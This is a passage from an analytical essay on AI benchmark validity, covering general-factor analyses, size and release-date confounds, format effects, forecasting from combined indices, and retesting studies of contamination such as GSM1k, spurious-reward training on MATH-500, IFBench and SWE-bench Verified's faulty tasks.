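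Nine of the 12 tests come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor, but reply that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, which are also alike, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. That is a fair reply about the subject matter, but it doesn't address leaked questions or a shared answer format, which could make models' scores agree without affecting people's in the same way. The models are also not independent, because many open models are adjusted copies of a few others. The researchers removed near-duplicates largely by comparing names and sizes, so any related models with dissimilar names stayed in the sample.

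### Allowing for size and release date

Scores on two benchmarks can rise together because a third factor affects both. Model size and release date are the obvious candidates, since larger and newer models tend to score higher across benchmarks.

Kearns tested how much model size contributes to the correlation between scores, using 4,395 open models and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense. The average rank correlation between the parts was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, three quarters of its original value, and some pairs of tasks now correlated slightly negatively.

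Kearns nonetheless concludes that the general factor is a proxy for size, and makes the same criticism of Ilić and Gignac's factor. The thesis doesn't quite support this. In its simplest analysis, one factor accounts for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and size explains a little under half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns's preferred analysis includes size and puts the scores on a logistic scale. The dominant factor then disappears, and the two largest account for 41% and 36%. But when Kearns used the logistic scale without including size, the two largest accounted for 41% and 37%. The change of scale therefore split the dominant factor, and including size made hardly any difference.

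Size also differs from a lenient grader as a common cause of higher scores. If a model is better at both arithmetic and translation because it is larger, both improvements are real, so the part of the agreement that size explains shouldn't be treated as an artifact. Adjusting for size helps show whether tests agree only because they all reflect size. In these data, size explains only part of the agreement.

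Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the corresponding analysis for release date, mainly using the scores of 19 models on five tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The largest component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each test. Two tests that shared nothing but time trends this strong would still correlate at about 0.5 to 0.7, which is close to Epoch AI's median of 0.68 across categories. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each test, the largest component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. Progress may not follow a straight line, so some of the time trend may remain in that figure, but release date doesn't seem to fully explain why the scores rise together.

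Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer suggests that developers had all been training larger versions of the same design, and then began to specialise. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With only seven models in each group, one unusual model can change the result a great deal. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when models score near the top of a test, their scores on it correlate less with their scores on other tests, even if their abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer's own checks didn't confirm a second factor in either period.

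Krakauer also finds that after subtracting the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlate negatively, and the average correlation is −0.24. Arithmetic alone would give nearly the same average, though Krakauer takes it as a sign that models trade one skill against another. The five tests have almost equal weight in the factor, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. A model that does better than the factor predicts on one test therefore has to do worse on others, and with five tests this makes the average correlation about −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate positively, as do school mathematics and programming.

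### What a benchmark's label is worth

The tests in Kearns's data are all multiple choice, and most of Ilić and Gignac's are too. Desai and colleagues used a more varied set, so their results are better evidence on whether scores agree because of what a benchmark tests or because of how it tests it. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities (labelled knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 for safety (under seven labels, such as bias and refusal). They excluded four benchmarks on which the models scored nearly the same and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

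If benchmarks' capability labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Among the capabilities, only summarisation showed this pattern.

Desai and colleagues checked this with models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted whether they were correct, once by giving each model a single ability and once by giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by the chance that a prediction ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Using separate abilities improved this measure by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge improved predictions no more than separating one reasoning test from another.

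The method can detect a real difference between abilities. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks check whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062.

Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly or not at all, which may mean that a word like "bias" covers several different things. Some of these benchmarks seemed to measure a capability instead. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly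 with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

The researchers then tested the effect of format, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They distinguished multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers graded by another language model. In a regression predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they separated only the benchmarks graded by a language model from all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

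This is the best direct evidence so far that AI benchmarks share method effects of the kind Campbell and Fiske described. But refusal reflects behaviour more than ability, so the result might be weaker among capability benchmarks alone. The researchers also didn't subtract the general factor before comparing labels, and a strong general factor could hide smaller but real differences between, say, reasoning and knowledge. They do report that their findings hold separately for models released before and after October 2024.

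Benchmarks on different subjects aren't necessarily independent. Suppose a model improves on a law benchmark where another language model grades the free-form answers. A second law benchmark with an answer key would be a better check on that gain than a medicine benchmark with the same grader.

### One underlying ability, or many that developers pay for

Even if every test were free of such faults, scores could rise together for two different reasons, which Epoch AI's post on Gemini 3 describes as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay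 to improve all of those abilities.

There are precedents for both narrow and broad capability gains. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks they had not been trained for.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so the post examines the variation that remains after removing the general component. In the data behind the ECI, which then covered 39 benchmarks, the largest component accounted for about half of the variation. The second was only slightly larger than chance would produce. It contrasted computer use and other agent tasks, where a model works through many steps, with video, visual prediction and very hard mathematics. The post calls this component "Claudiness" because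 a colleague of its author recognised the pattern as "Claude", and the five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models.

Some of this pattern follows from the method. When the first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, any second component has to set some benchmarks against others. The five lowest models were also all from OpenAI, so the dimension could equally be named after OpenAI, with the sign reversed. Many of the scores come from outside sources that don't run every model with the same harness, so part of the difference may come from the software around the models. Still, random noise would be unlikely to sort models by company, and the profile fits Anthropic's reputation for programming and agents.

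The domain versions of the ECI make the same comparison easier to read. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, these versions keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate a model's capability from its scores in one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Domain scores help check a claim of general improvement because they can show a sudden jump confined to one domain. They can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than programming over several years, because Epoch AI sets the two anchor models at 130 and 150 in every domain.

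Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general ECI would suggest. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECI.

Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, and the post presents it that way. Anthropic worked hard on programming agents, but its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The gap later narrowed, which is consistent with either world, because Anthropic may have invested in mathematics or its models may have improved generally. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material is also some evidence for the contingent world, but they might spend that money even if training in one industry carried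 over well to others.

For someone judging a new model, the deep and contingent worlds differ most on tasks that no developer has targeted. In either world, if a company worked to improve its model at programming and succeeded, the gain is real, and if it did the same for nineteen kinds of task, its table of nineteen benchmarks is accurate. In the deep world, the table is also good evidence about how the model will do on a twentieth kind of task. In the contingent world, it is evidence about that task only if the company, or somebody whose data it used, had already worked on it.

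The post suggests testing models on something unusual that is not in their training data, and checking whether the scores follow the general component. Researchers could do this quite precisely with the formula of Ho and colleagues. They would estimate the new test's difficulty and slope from half of the models, predict the other half's scores from their existing capability values, and measure the error. The models would need similar release dates, because otherwise the general rise in scores over time would make the predictions look good whether or not the gains were real. Outsiders also don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. The best-known candidate tests are also a biased sample, because a benchmark attracts attention when leading models do badly on it.

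A training experiment would avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers could train some copies of one open model on programming alone and others on mathematics alone, then measure how much each copy improves at the other subject and at tasks related to neither. This would show directly how far a gain spreads, which correlations among finished commercial models can't do because the developers of those models were trying to improve many things at once.

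## Do gains on many benchmarks predict later results better than one jump?

Correlations among finished models may be useful for prediction even though they can't show how far a gain spreads. If models that improve on many tests at once go on to do well, and models that improve on one test often don't, a reader can act on that without knowing why. "Later results" can mean three things. Researchers can use some of a model's scores to predict its score on another benchmark, past models to predict the performance of unreleased ones, or benchmark scores to predict how well a model does real work. Most published studies do the first.

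Gains on many benchmarks should be more informative than one jump because averaging reduces the errors that the benchmarks don't share. Suppose each benchmark's measurement error varies as much as the real gains do. The average of several benchmarks then explains a share *m*/(*m* + 1) of the variation in real gains, where *m* is the effective number of independent benchmarks. One jump explains 50%, and five jumps with unrelated errors explain 83%. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the five jumps count as only 1.67 independent benchmarks and explain 63%. The advantage could be large or modest, depending on how much error the benchmarks share.

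### Predicting another benchmark for the same models

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests every model itself with one harness. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Zhu calls four of the benchmarks "economic" because they imitate paid professional work or jobs with many steps and tools: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, saving the plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard. This limits later changes of method, but the scores were already public, so Zhu may have known some of them when writing the plan.

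Zhu first tested whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it accounted for more variation than the matching factor in random data of the same size. With each of the 12 benchmarks contributing one unit of variation, the first factor accounted for 9.53 units, above the random-data limit of 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below its limit of 1.57, so the economic benchmarks did not qualify as a separate group. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway and controlled for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor. But AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, loaded more heavily on it than τ²-Bench or τ³-Banking did, so "economic" is a doubtful name for that factor.

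The first of the three factors accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu subtracted a straight-line date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the effect of date on the factor's share is very uncertain. With one row for each of 89 base models, the share fell by 24.1 points. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points after misreading a result in Kearns's thesis, so it matters little that the 14.9-point fall missed it.

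The second test was predictive, and Zhu calls it leave-one-benchmark-out. It works as follows:

1. Remove one economic benchmark, such as GDPval, and keep the other eleven as predictors.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
3. In the other four groups, put the scores on a common scale, run the factor analysis on the eleven predictors, and fit a regression that predicts GDPval from the result.
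4. Apply the same scale, factor weights and regression to the group set aside, and record the errors.
5. Repeat until every group has had its turn, then do the same for the other three economic benchmarks.

Zhu re-estimated the factors each time because configurations used to set the weights would be easier to predict. The table gives the best result for each kind of information.

| Information used | Variance explained in held-out economic scores |
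|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other scores | 77% |
| First factor only | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 80% |

A simple average of the benchmark scores provides most of the predictive power, and adding it to release timing and scale improves predictions a great deal. The first factor alone predicts poorly, probably because Zhu's procedure rotates the factors, which spreads general ability across all three. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The reduction was slightly larger for the other eight benchmarks, averaging 0.048, so the extra information in the factors is not specific to economic tasks.

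The advantage of three factors also depends on the prediction method. Zhu's main results use ridge regression, which fits a linear formula and penalises large coefficients. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits. With both tree methods, three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, raising the squared error by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other. The ridge result deserves more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate to begin with and 96 rows is little data for them. Still, a gain of four percentage points that reverses under another reasonable method is a weak reason to prefer several factors to an average.

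Zhu's test was also fairly easy in one respect, because it kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, along with Terminal-Bench Hard, which is closely related to Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu describes withholding the whole economic group as "the sharper test we did not run".

The 77% also concerns levels of performance, whereas a reader of an announcement wants to know about a gain. An average can separate strong models from weak ones very well and still predict the gain from one model to the next poorly. The average's typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors for a model and its predecessor were unrelated, the error in the predicted difference between them would be 0.47 × √2, or about 0.67, which is larger than a real gain of half a standard deviation. Two models from one developer probably have similar errors, which would partly cancel, but Zhu's figures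 don't show by how much.

Ho and colleagues come closer to comparing many benchmarks with one. They used their combined index, the basis of the ECI, to predict METR's time horizons, which the index doesn't include. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%. Twenty of the 38 single benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. The other 18 explained a median of 62%, and two of them, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, predicted worse than guessing the average.

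This favours the index, but the comparison is uneven. The index shared about 26 models with METR's data, which left only about ten for the test. Six single benchmarks did better than the index, including FrontierMath at 97%, but none of the six had more than 13 models. Each benchmark covered a different set of models, so it would be fairer to compare the index with each one on the same models. The split was also random, so later models could help to predict earlier ones.

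The best benchmarks for predicting a company's scorecard may differ from the best ones for checking it. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and tried to predict missing scores from the others. Hiding every other benchmark on the same subject made no detectable difference to their prediction errors, but hiding the most closely correlated benchmarks increased them. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes that a benchmark unlike all the others is a poor choice for predicting them. Such a benchmark may still be a good choice for catching an artifact, because it is less likely to share the other benchmarks' errors.

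### What happens after training for one benchmark

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the training experiment proposed above, within programming. They used seven public models that other teams had made by training open models on bug-fixing tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. That training had raised the models' scores on the benchmark by 13 to 33 points.

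The researchers compared each model with its untrained base on four other coding tests. Three used the code of Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In these, the models had to write a missing method (a small unit of code) from its description, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. The fourth test was LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. If the training had improved general coding ability, the improvement should have been easy to see on the Django tests.

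| Test | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Range of changes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a missing method | 6 | 1 | −47.1 to +4.7 |
| Completing a method | 1 | 6 | −48.8 to +0.8 |
| Repairing a method | 1 | 6 | −33.4 to +4.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 | −8.5 to +2.1 |

Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in ten. Some of the largest falls come from two models that sometimes failed to follow the instructions. Without those two, scores fell in 11 comparisons and rose in nine, about what we would expect if training had no effect on these tests. Each model attempted each of 359 Django test items once, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and small changes mean little. But improvements of 13 to 33 points on one benchmark came with no consistent improvement on the others.

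Shibaev and colleagues also trained two open models separately on each of the Django tasks. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, but scores fell in 13 of 18 comparisons on the other tests.

These results are good evidence against treating a SWE-bench score as a measure of coding in general, but weaker evidence that the SWE-bench gains were artifacts. The seven models had been trained to search a large code base, edit files and work through a bug over many steps. The researchers tested them without the tools for that work, so they could have missed a real improvement in it. The models are also small by current standards, and companies train the leading models on a much wider range of tasks.

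Ho and colleagues looked for the same problem in models from major developers. They compared nine benchmarks that at least one large developer had used in its own publications with ten that none had, all dating from 2024 or later. If developers had been training for the benchmarks they report, their models should look more capable on the first group. The models did look more capable there, by 0.12 units on the index, or about two and a half months of progress at the rate the researchers estimate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences of similar size, so this is not clear evidence of targeted training. But the result is an average over many models, so heavy targeting in one model would hardly affect it.

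### Predicting later models

Early work in this area used scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Finding one usually requires training a series of models of different sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the published scores of existing models instead. It reduced the scores to a few components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. It then related the components to training compute within each model family and used them to predict other results, including performance on agent tasks. This showed that a summary of standard benchmarks could be useful for forecasting, but the method needs several scores from a new model family before it can make predictions about it.

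In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each forecasting method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the best models in the next. Predicting a benchmark score directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 8.2 points when they used the date to predict a single-number summary of the other benchmarks (their first principal component), and used that summary to predict the score. Replacing the summary with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, gave an error of 9.5 points. Using the summary therefore worked better than using release date alone, but the study didn't compare the summary with any one benchmark used in its place, and few models counted towards these errors.

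Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how prediction error changes with the number of known benchmark scores. For each of 27 models, they fitted their method only to models released earlier, revealed some of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. This is the nearest thing to a forward test of many benchmarks against one, but each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error, so the reported median would fall as more scores were revealed even if the real predictions got no better. For a model with 25 scores, revealing ten leaves 15 real predictions, and the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of those 15.

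The predicted result was always a score on another public benchmark, and about half of the scores came from the models' own developers. Some of the predictive success may therefore come from shared evaluation harnesses rather than shared ability.

Forecasts of overall progress face a different problem, because the trend itself can change. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on their index, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that line gives roughly 4.4 units by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5, which they translate into a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They also found that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have given slightly too low a forecast for the following year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just after that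 date and set every later record in their data.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Because the two measures agree, the speedup is less likely to be a quirk of either one. But both depend heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reasoning models are easiest to train on those tasks, so both measures could overstate the change in other kinds of work. Readers also can't infer from a general trend whether one company's latest jump will last.

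### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have checked whether past jumps lasted more often when other evidence supported them at the time, though existing results make this plausible. The link between benchmark gains and real work is also mostly untested. Zhu leaves it open, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests of common sense, describes the relationship between benchmark scores and practical usefulness as "relatively unmapped". The study distinguishes criterion validity, which is whether differences in score match differences in an outside result, from incremental validity, which is whether a score adds anything to a general measure of capability. A direct test of corroboration would need to assess both.

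Researchers could start with the archive that Zeng and Papailiopoulos maintain. In August 2026 it held 8,713 scores for 283 models on 712 benchmarks, with release dates and details of how testers ran the models. The sample should include every release in which a model beat its predecessor by more than a fixed margin on the benchmark its developer emphasised, because choosing jumps from memory would favour famous successes and failures.

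For each jump, the researchers would record the model's gains on other tests, using only scores public by the end of its first month. Tests run by a different operator and scored by a different grader should count for more. Some models will have no such scores and need their own category, because a missing score doesn't mean the model failed to improve. Outsiders also tend to test the models they expect to be good, so grouping models without scores with those that showed no gain could make corroboration look more useful than it is.

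The outcome should be the new model's gain over its predecessor on tasks written after the new model's release, measured at least six months after that release. Outsiders would run both models with the same harness and add real work where they could. The outcome should exclude the benchmarks used as corroboration, because the same leak or grading error could otherwise distort both. Testers may need to run older models before companies withdraw them.

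The analysis would predict the later gain from the headline jump alone, from the average gain on other tests alone, and from both together. It would also need to control for the developer, the release date and the size of the jump. Selective reporting by itself will tend to make headline jumps shrink on retesting. Also predicting the later gain from a single benchmark chosen in advance would show how much of the average's advantage comes from avoiding selective reporting.

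The number of releases seriously limits this comparison. Suppose 80% of corroborated jumps last, compared with 60% of uncorroborated ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 160 releases, split evenly between the two groups. If only 50% of uncorroborated jumps last, they would need about 80 in total. Each release should count once, however many of its scores rose, because those rises can share a cause. Of the 283 models in the archive, 129 have at least 15 scores on benchmarks with scores from enough other models, and some of those 129 have no predecessor for comparison.

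## Retesting on new questions of the same kind

Testers can check a single jump without waiting for 160 releases. They keep the ability and the format fixed, replace the questions, and see whether the new model keeps its lead over its predecessor. If it had memorised the old questions, much of the lead should disappear. The check is narrow because the new questions usually come with the old format, grader and harness. It can reveal that the old questions leaked, but it can't show that the ability carries over to other work.

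### Four ways to get new questions

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers or wording of old questions | Memorised answers and exact wording | Memorised methods for those particular questions |
| Write new questions that match the old ones | Memorised questions, answers and methods | Training for the general style of the test |
| Use questions dated after the model's training | Any leak before that date | Training for the style; leaks into later versions of the model |
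| Keep the questions private | Leaks through the public internet | Training for the style; leaks through the companies' own servers |

A program can easily make endless variants of a question by changing its numbers, but Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, point out that such variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Questions published after a model's training are often scarce. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, supplies 30 a year, so a score of 50% has a standard error of nine percentage points. Zhang and colleagues had to send their private questions to the companies' servers, so they held back a few finished questions so that anyone could later check whether the others had leaked.

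New questions can also be harder than the old ones. Models make more mistakes with larger numbers, competitions vary in difficulty from year to year, and people who write questions today may pick the kind that current models fail. A lower score alone therefore doesn't show that the old score was inflated.

### Telling a harder test from an inflated score

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop from an old test to a new one into three parts:

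old score − new score = adaptation to the old questions + difference in difficulty + chance

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs used to test whether models can name what each one shows. Researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 images. They repeated the original procedure, taking photographs from the same website and period and giving nearly the same instructions to the paid workers who checked them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, and chance could account for about one point of that drop.

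The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new questions than older models did. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, so the gap between them grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. The order of the models hardly changed. The gains measured on the old test therefore carried over to the new one, even though every model's score dropped.

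Difficulty is the more likely cause of the drop. For each photograph, Recht and colleagues knew what share of the workers had said it showed the object in question. When they built a test from the photographs with the highest shares, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, instead of 11.8 points lower. Both versions had correct labels, so a seemingly small change in how images were selected moved scores by about 14 points. The experiment can't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

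An older model can serve as a control for difficulty. If its training ended before anyone published either set of questions, it can't have memorised them, so its drop in score is an estimate of how much harder the new set is. Suppose an older model falls from 60% on the original set to 52% on the new one, and a newer model falls from 80% to 62%. Subtracting the older model's 8-point drop from the newer model's 18-point drop leaves 10 points that difficulty doesn't explain. But added difficulty lowers a score by fewer points when the score is near 100%, so the logistic curve from the ECI gives a better estimate. On that curve, the extra difficulty that takes the older model from 60% to 52% should take the newer one from 80% to about 74%, which leaves 12 points unexplained. The control is useless if the older model scores close to zero on both sets.

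### School mathematics

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written by people, without language models, to match the school word problems in GSM8K. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the difficulty. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on text older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. These models are poor at such problems, so the human results are better evidence that the new set is no harder.

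The models with the largest drops scored about eight points lower on the new problems. Nearly all Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the scores of the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hardly fell. For a model near 80%, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a small drop in one model is weak evidence. The drops across two families are stronger evidence, because the leading models scored nearly the same on both tests. Even the inflated scores reflected some ability, as Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

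Leaked questions explain only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and hardly dropped, while one of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having been trained on the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or picked whichever version of a model scored best on it. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The company probably didn't clean the data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it was trained on the test.

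### Better scores from random rewards

Later work on mathematics has been harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem several times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, this way. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, by 29.1 points, while giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

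Some of the gain probably came from the harness. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's releases or in standardised tests. So training may have taught the models little more than the answer format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that one odd prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training.

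Researchers disagree about the rest. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in the training method that limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A word with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but a word at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, which is impossible. Random updates can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason by writing code, which Shao and colleagues consider useful on these problems. The share of its answers that used code this way rose from 65% to over 90%.

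Wu and colleagues attribute Qwen's gain to contamination. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. Neither model completed any of the newer questions in LiveMathBench. Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. The training experiment is weaker evidence that memory caused the gain, because the new problems were long decimal calculations, which differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and also concludes that random rewards activate memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes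 much of what it sets out to show.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that clipping gives too weak a signal to explain them. Chen and colleagues argue that a strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards do it little harm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of one OLMo model, saved shortly before and after it began training on more specialised material. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. On newly generated problems, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues think that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but seldom uses. Results varied widely between runs,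 and the paper's most striking figures come from the best of many runs.

Gains on generated problems show that random rewards can help without a leak, although a leak may still explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open and notes that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. That test has only 30 problems, so this is modest evidence. Whichever explanation is right, the model gained 21 points without being told which answers were right, so a jump of that size on an old public benchmark doesn't show that a model has learned new mathematics.

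### Following instructions

IFEval tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences. It uses only 25 types of instruction, and many models score above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new types. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. The paper concludes that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular instructions rather than the general skill.

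The gap doesn't establish this, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose the new instructions to be challenging. One asks for a text with two statements for every question, which would be hard for a model whether or not it had seen IFEval. Their training experiments are better evidence, because they change the training while keeping the tests the same. They trained a model on 29 other types of instruction, plus between 5 and 25 types from IFEval. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number added affected the IFBench score less. A model can therefore improve on IFEval by training on its types of instruction without improving as much on others.

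Training on a wide variety of instructions did carry over to IFBench. One model rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Another ended lower on IFEval, at 87.8%, but higher on IFBench, at 53.7%. This reversal is better evidence that the two tests measure different things than the overall gap in scores is, because a uniformly harder test would lower both models' scores without changing their order.

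### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench uses problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and released the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI also wanted to use it in its safety framework to judge how far models could act on their own. The benchmark became a standard item in model announcements. After large early gains, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

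That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting the score. Engineers had examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as the function name `get_annotation`. Others checked for fixes to different problems. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%.

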